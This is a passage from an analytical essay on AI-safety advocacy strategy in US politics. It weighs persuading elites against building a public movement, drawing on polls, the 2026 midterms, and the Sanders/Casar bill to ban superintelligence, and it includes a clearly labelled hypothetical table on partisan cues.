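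Some voters also have more influence on legislators than others. *Bottom Up?* analyzed more than 122 million Twitter messages that state and national actors sent in 2018 and 2021. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the research center behind the study, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians when choosing which issues to discuss, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own state. This pattern suggests that a small group of active Republicans who worry about AI would influence a Republican legislator more than a large number of mildly worried voters, although discussing an issue online isn't the same as legislating on it.

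*Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on how AI became a policy issue in the United States, found that ordinary people seemed to have done little to put AI's social and ethical effects on the agenda or to shape early policy. Experts mostly did both. This finding favors persuading elites first, but it describes a period when few voters had used a chatbot and politicians faced little public pressure over AI.

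### A strategist's warning to Republicans

Politicians often learn about voters from campaign strategists. In a December 2025 memo to Republican leaders in Congress, obtained by the news outlet NOTUS, the Republican strategist Chapin Fay called federal preemption "politically fraught" and advised the party not to tie itself to a "historically unpopular tech industry." He wanted candidates to show voters, especially young ones, that they did not side with Big Tech.

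The memo shows public opinion reaching politicians without a mass movement, through only polls and a strategist who thought they mattered. But Trump signed his order against state AI laws that same month, and several House Republicans told NOTUS they did not expect it to cost the party seats. Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket federal ban on state rules but doubted that anyone would vote against Republicans because of it. Clay Higgins of Louisiana said he didn't really care about the politics.

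Fay and Donalds differed over whether voters would punish the party, so they could disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every poll about AI. Fay's advice was also about jobs, young voters and unpopular companies rather than extinction, so a politician could follow it by attacking Big Tech without ever voting to require safety tests.

### From opinion to votes

The November 2026 midterms were the first national test of whether voters would punish candidates over AI, though only on the issue of data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters said data centers were a major factor in their vote. Most voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

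A Republican leader could reasonably conclude that promoting data centers annoys the party's voters without losing many of them. The exit polls can't show how many Republicans stayed home, or how many swing voters changed their votes over data centers. "A major factor" is also an easy answer to give when a pollster asks directly. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the issue that mattered most to the country and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for every other issue combined.

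Turning concern into a reason to vote, call or donate is therefore the weakest step in the public-first strategy. Every step in the public version of the elite-first strategy is stronger, except avoiding a backlash. Messages that change opinions may not move people to act, either. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI made people want more government action but did not clearly make them more willing to sign a petition.

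Advocates can influence legislators without making AI most voters' top issue. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. If one in a thousand voters called about AI in a district of 500,000 voters, their legislator would get 500 calls. These callers would be the kind of small, committed issue public that Converse described, and building one is a different job from persuading the average voter. Calls may work less well in Congress, where offices receive far more of them and opponents can organize their own.

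### What people in AI safety recommend

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues for focusing on policymakers and experts. Its author says most people won't care about a remote, strange risk until it causes severe harm, which may be too late, and that lobbying is faster than changing millions of minds. In the author's view, the best-handled dangers, such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts, were "quietly taken care of by bureaucrats" without popular demand. The author adds that voters seemed to have played no part in most of the concrete AI policy up to then, including Biden's executive order and chip export controls.

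The best objection is that no industry profits from asteroids, while AI companies profit from AI and can spend heavily against rules they dislike. Officials who have worked without public attention have few allies against that spending. The executive order is an awkward example for the same reason, since Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and few voters would have noticed.

The commentator Anton Leicht also opposes building a popular movement, but for a different reason. He fears that a movement for everyone worried about AI would drop extinction risk and campaign for data center bans and child safety laws instead. Transformer reports that he sees AI safety's main assets as its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and thinks a badly run movement could destroy both.

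Converse's reasoning suggests, however, that vague, weakly held support is the first to give way when a party leader opposes it. Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the groups that turn up will decide what is in it. If AI safety stays out of politics, he argues, "its concerns will be left out."

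Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* takes the opposite side from both the forum post and Leicht. It calls for a "massive mainstream global movement" and argues that public concern drives government action, not the other way around. Wilson points to campaigns against nuclear weapons and for action on climate change. He also ran a pilot study in which 100 people each read one short text about AI risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned.

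This study is weak evidence. It had no control group, 20 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and people judged for themselves how much they had changed. In the AI Impacts polls, which asked for an estimate before and after reading, most people's answers didn't change. The history is also less one-sided than Wilson suggests, because party leaders did much to shape opinion on climate change. The bigger problem, according to his own summary of earlier polling, is that people support regulation but don't treat AI as a crisis. Three minutes of reading may raise their concern without making them treat it as one.

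Other supporters of a movement want to start from worries people already have. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that advocates have to "take side roads," such as children's safety and data centers, "to get to the destination." McCoy calls these issues symptoms of a deeper problem, that a few unaccountable executives and investors hold too much power. Akshyae Singh trains online creators to explain AI risk to their own audiences, which would replace cues from distant experts with cues from people those audiences already trust.

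This plan gives more weight to salience than Wilson's does, because it begins with issues people already act on. But the evidence on data centers supports Leicht's worry, because most opponents seem to care mainly about local effects. A coalition needs at least one shared demand that also reduces catastrophic risk, such as independent testing, or its partners may leave once they get what they want.

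A movement also can't choose everyone who joins it. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and notes that decades of climate activism did not produce comparable attacks on oil executives. The argument is plausible, but opponents can use a single attack to discredit peaceful campaigners for years.

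Soares and Yudkowsky now try to persuade both elites and the public. After decades of treating public persuasion as a distraction, they wrote a book for a wide audience, and Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco. They also met privately with Senator Bernie Sanders. The two approaches can help each other, since a senator is more likely to listen when voters are asking about the same thing. But if the public campaign becomes identified with the left, a lobbyist who visits a Republican office to discuss safety tests will first have to address the campaign's association with Sanders.

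### When one side's politician takes up AI risk

Sanders is the clearest real example of a partisan champion for AI safety. He is an independent, but few Republicans would see him as neutral. On September 3, 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements with the same aim, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sanders's Senate office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

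News coverage almost immediately labeled the proposed superintelligence ban as progressive, and the headlines alone showed which side it came from. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) attributes the bill to leading progressives, who also wanted a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders urging candidates to "start talking about it now."

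Sanders probably can't raise general concern much among Democrats, because most already want more regulation. He can change what they ask for, since few probably had a view on banning superintelligence, and he may persuade some to treat it as a priority. But other Democrats are wary. In *Inside Democrats' AI division*, an anonymous House staffer saw as much risk as benefit in "taking the Bernie Sanders road" of simply condemning data centers. As long as the party's leaders stay quiet or disagree, Democratic voters will receive a weaker cue than they did on climate change.

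Among Republicans, the bill itself would probably lose support first. A Republican can reject a Sanders ban and still want AI companies to pass safety tests. But people may stop making that distinction over time, especially if conservative media describe every AI rule as part of Sanders's plan. Trump called the warnings a hoax and blamed Democrats in posts 11 days after Sanders's announcement, although Dario Amodei's essay was the more immediate trigger.

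Independents have less party loyalty, so they should judge the proposal more on its content. In the preemption poll, only 4% of them wanted Democratic leaders to support a ban on state AI laws. But many independents follow politics less closely, so fewer will hear what Sanders said. Those who lean toward a party also often react much like its members.

A week after the announcement, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress. If respondents were split evenly between Harris and Trump voters, at least 36% of the Trump voters must have supported the bill for the total to reach 68%, even if every Harris voter did. The bill would then have many supporters among Trump voters to lose. The poll came out before Trump's posts and before most voters could have heard the arguments against the bill, so it indicates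 the bill's initial appeal better than its prospects after a partisan fight.

Now suppose Sanders and a conservative Republican, such as Josh Hawley, made a joint statement calling for the same safety rules. The table compares this with Sanders making the statement alone. All the numbers are invented, and the changes in support for the rules are in percentage points.

| Group | Share of voters | Sanders alone | Joint statement |
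|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30% | +6 | +4 |
| Republicans | 30% | −6 | +4 |
| Independents | 40% | +1 | +2 |
| All voters | 100% | +0.4 | +3.2 |

When Sanders speaks alone, support barely changes overall and the partisan gap grows by 12 points. With the joint statement, support rises in every group and the gap stays the same. The sizes of these effects are guesses, because no experiment has tested a joint statement on AI, but some evidence supports their direction. In Berinsky's experiment on military intervention, opinion moved substantially when the two parties switched from united opposition to united support. Jacobson and colleagues argue that credible voices from outside the parties' usual alliances, especially academics, can keep support for AI laws bipartisan, while civil rights groups or technology executives can provoke the other side.

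The choice of Republican partner matters a great deal. In the POLITICO experiment, Trump's endorsement had more than twice the effect on his voters that Republican lawmakers' endorsement did, so the four-point gain among Republicans could easily disappear if he attacked the joint statement. Hawley's signature would still help, because it would be harder to tell Republicans that only Democrats wanted the rules.

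A joint statement also has a disadvantage, because journalists cover conflict, and two senators agreeing about safety tests is a less interesting story than Sanders demanding a ban while Trump calls the danger a hoax. Sanders alone might therefore draw more attention to AI, though a joint statement would do more to keep Republicans' support. Advocates who think lack of attention is the main problem have some reason to prefer the conflict. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, more than either party is likely to hold, so a champion who wins attention in one party will still need partners in the other.
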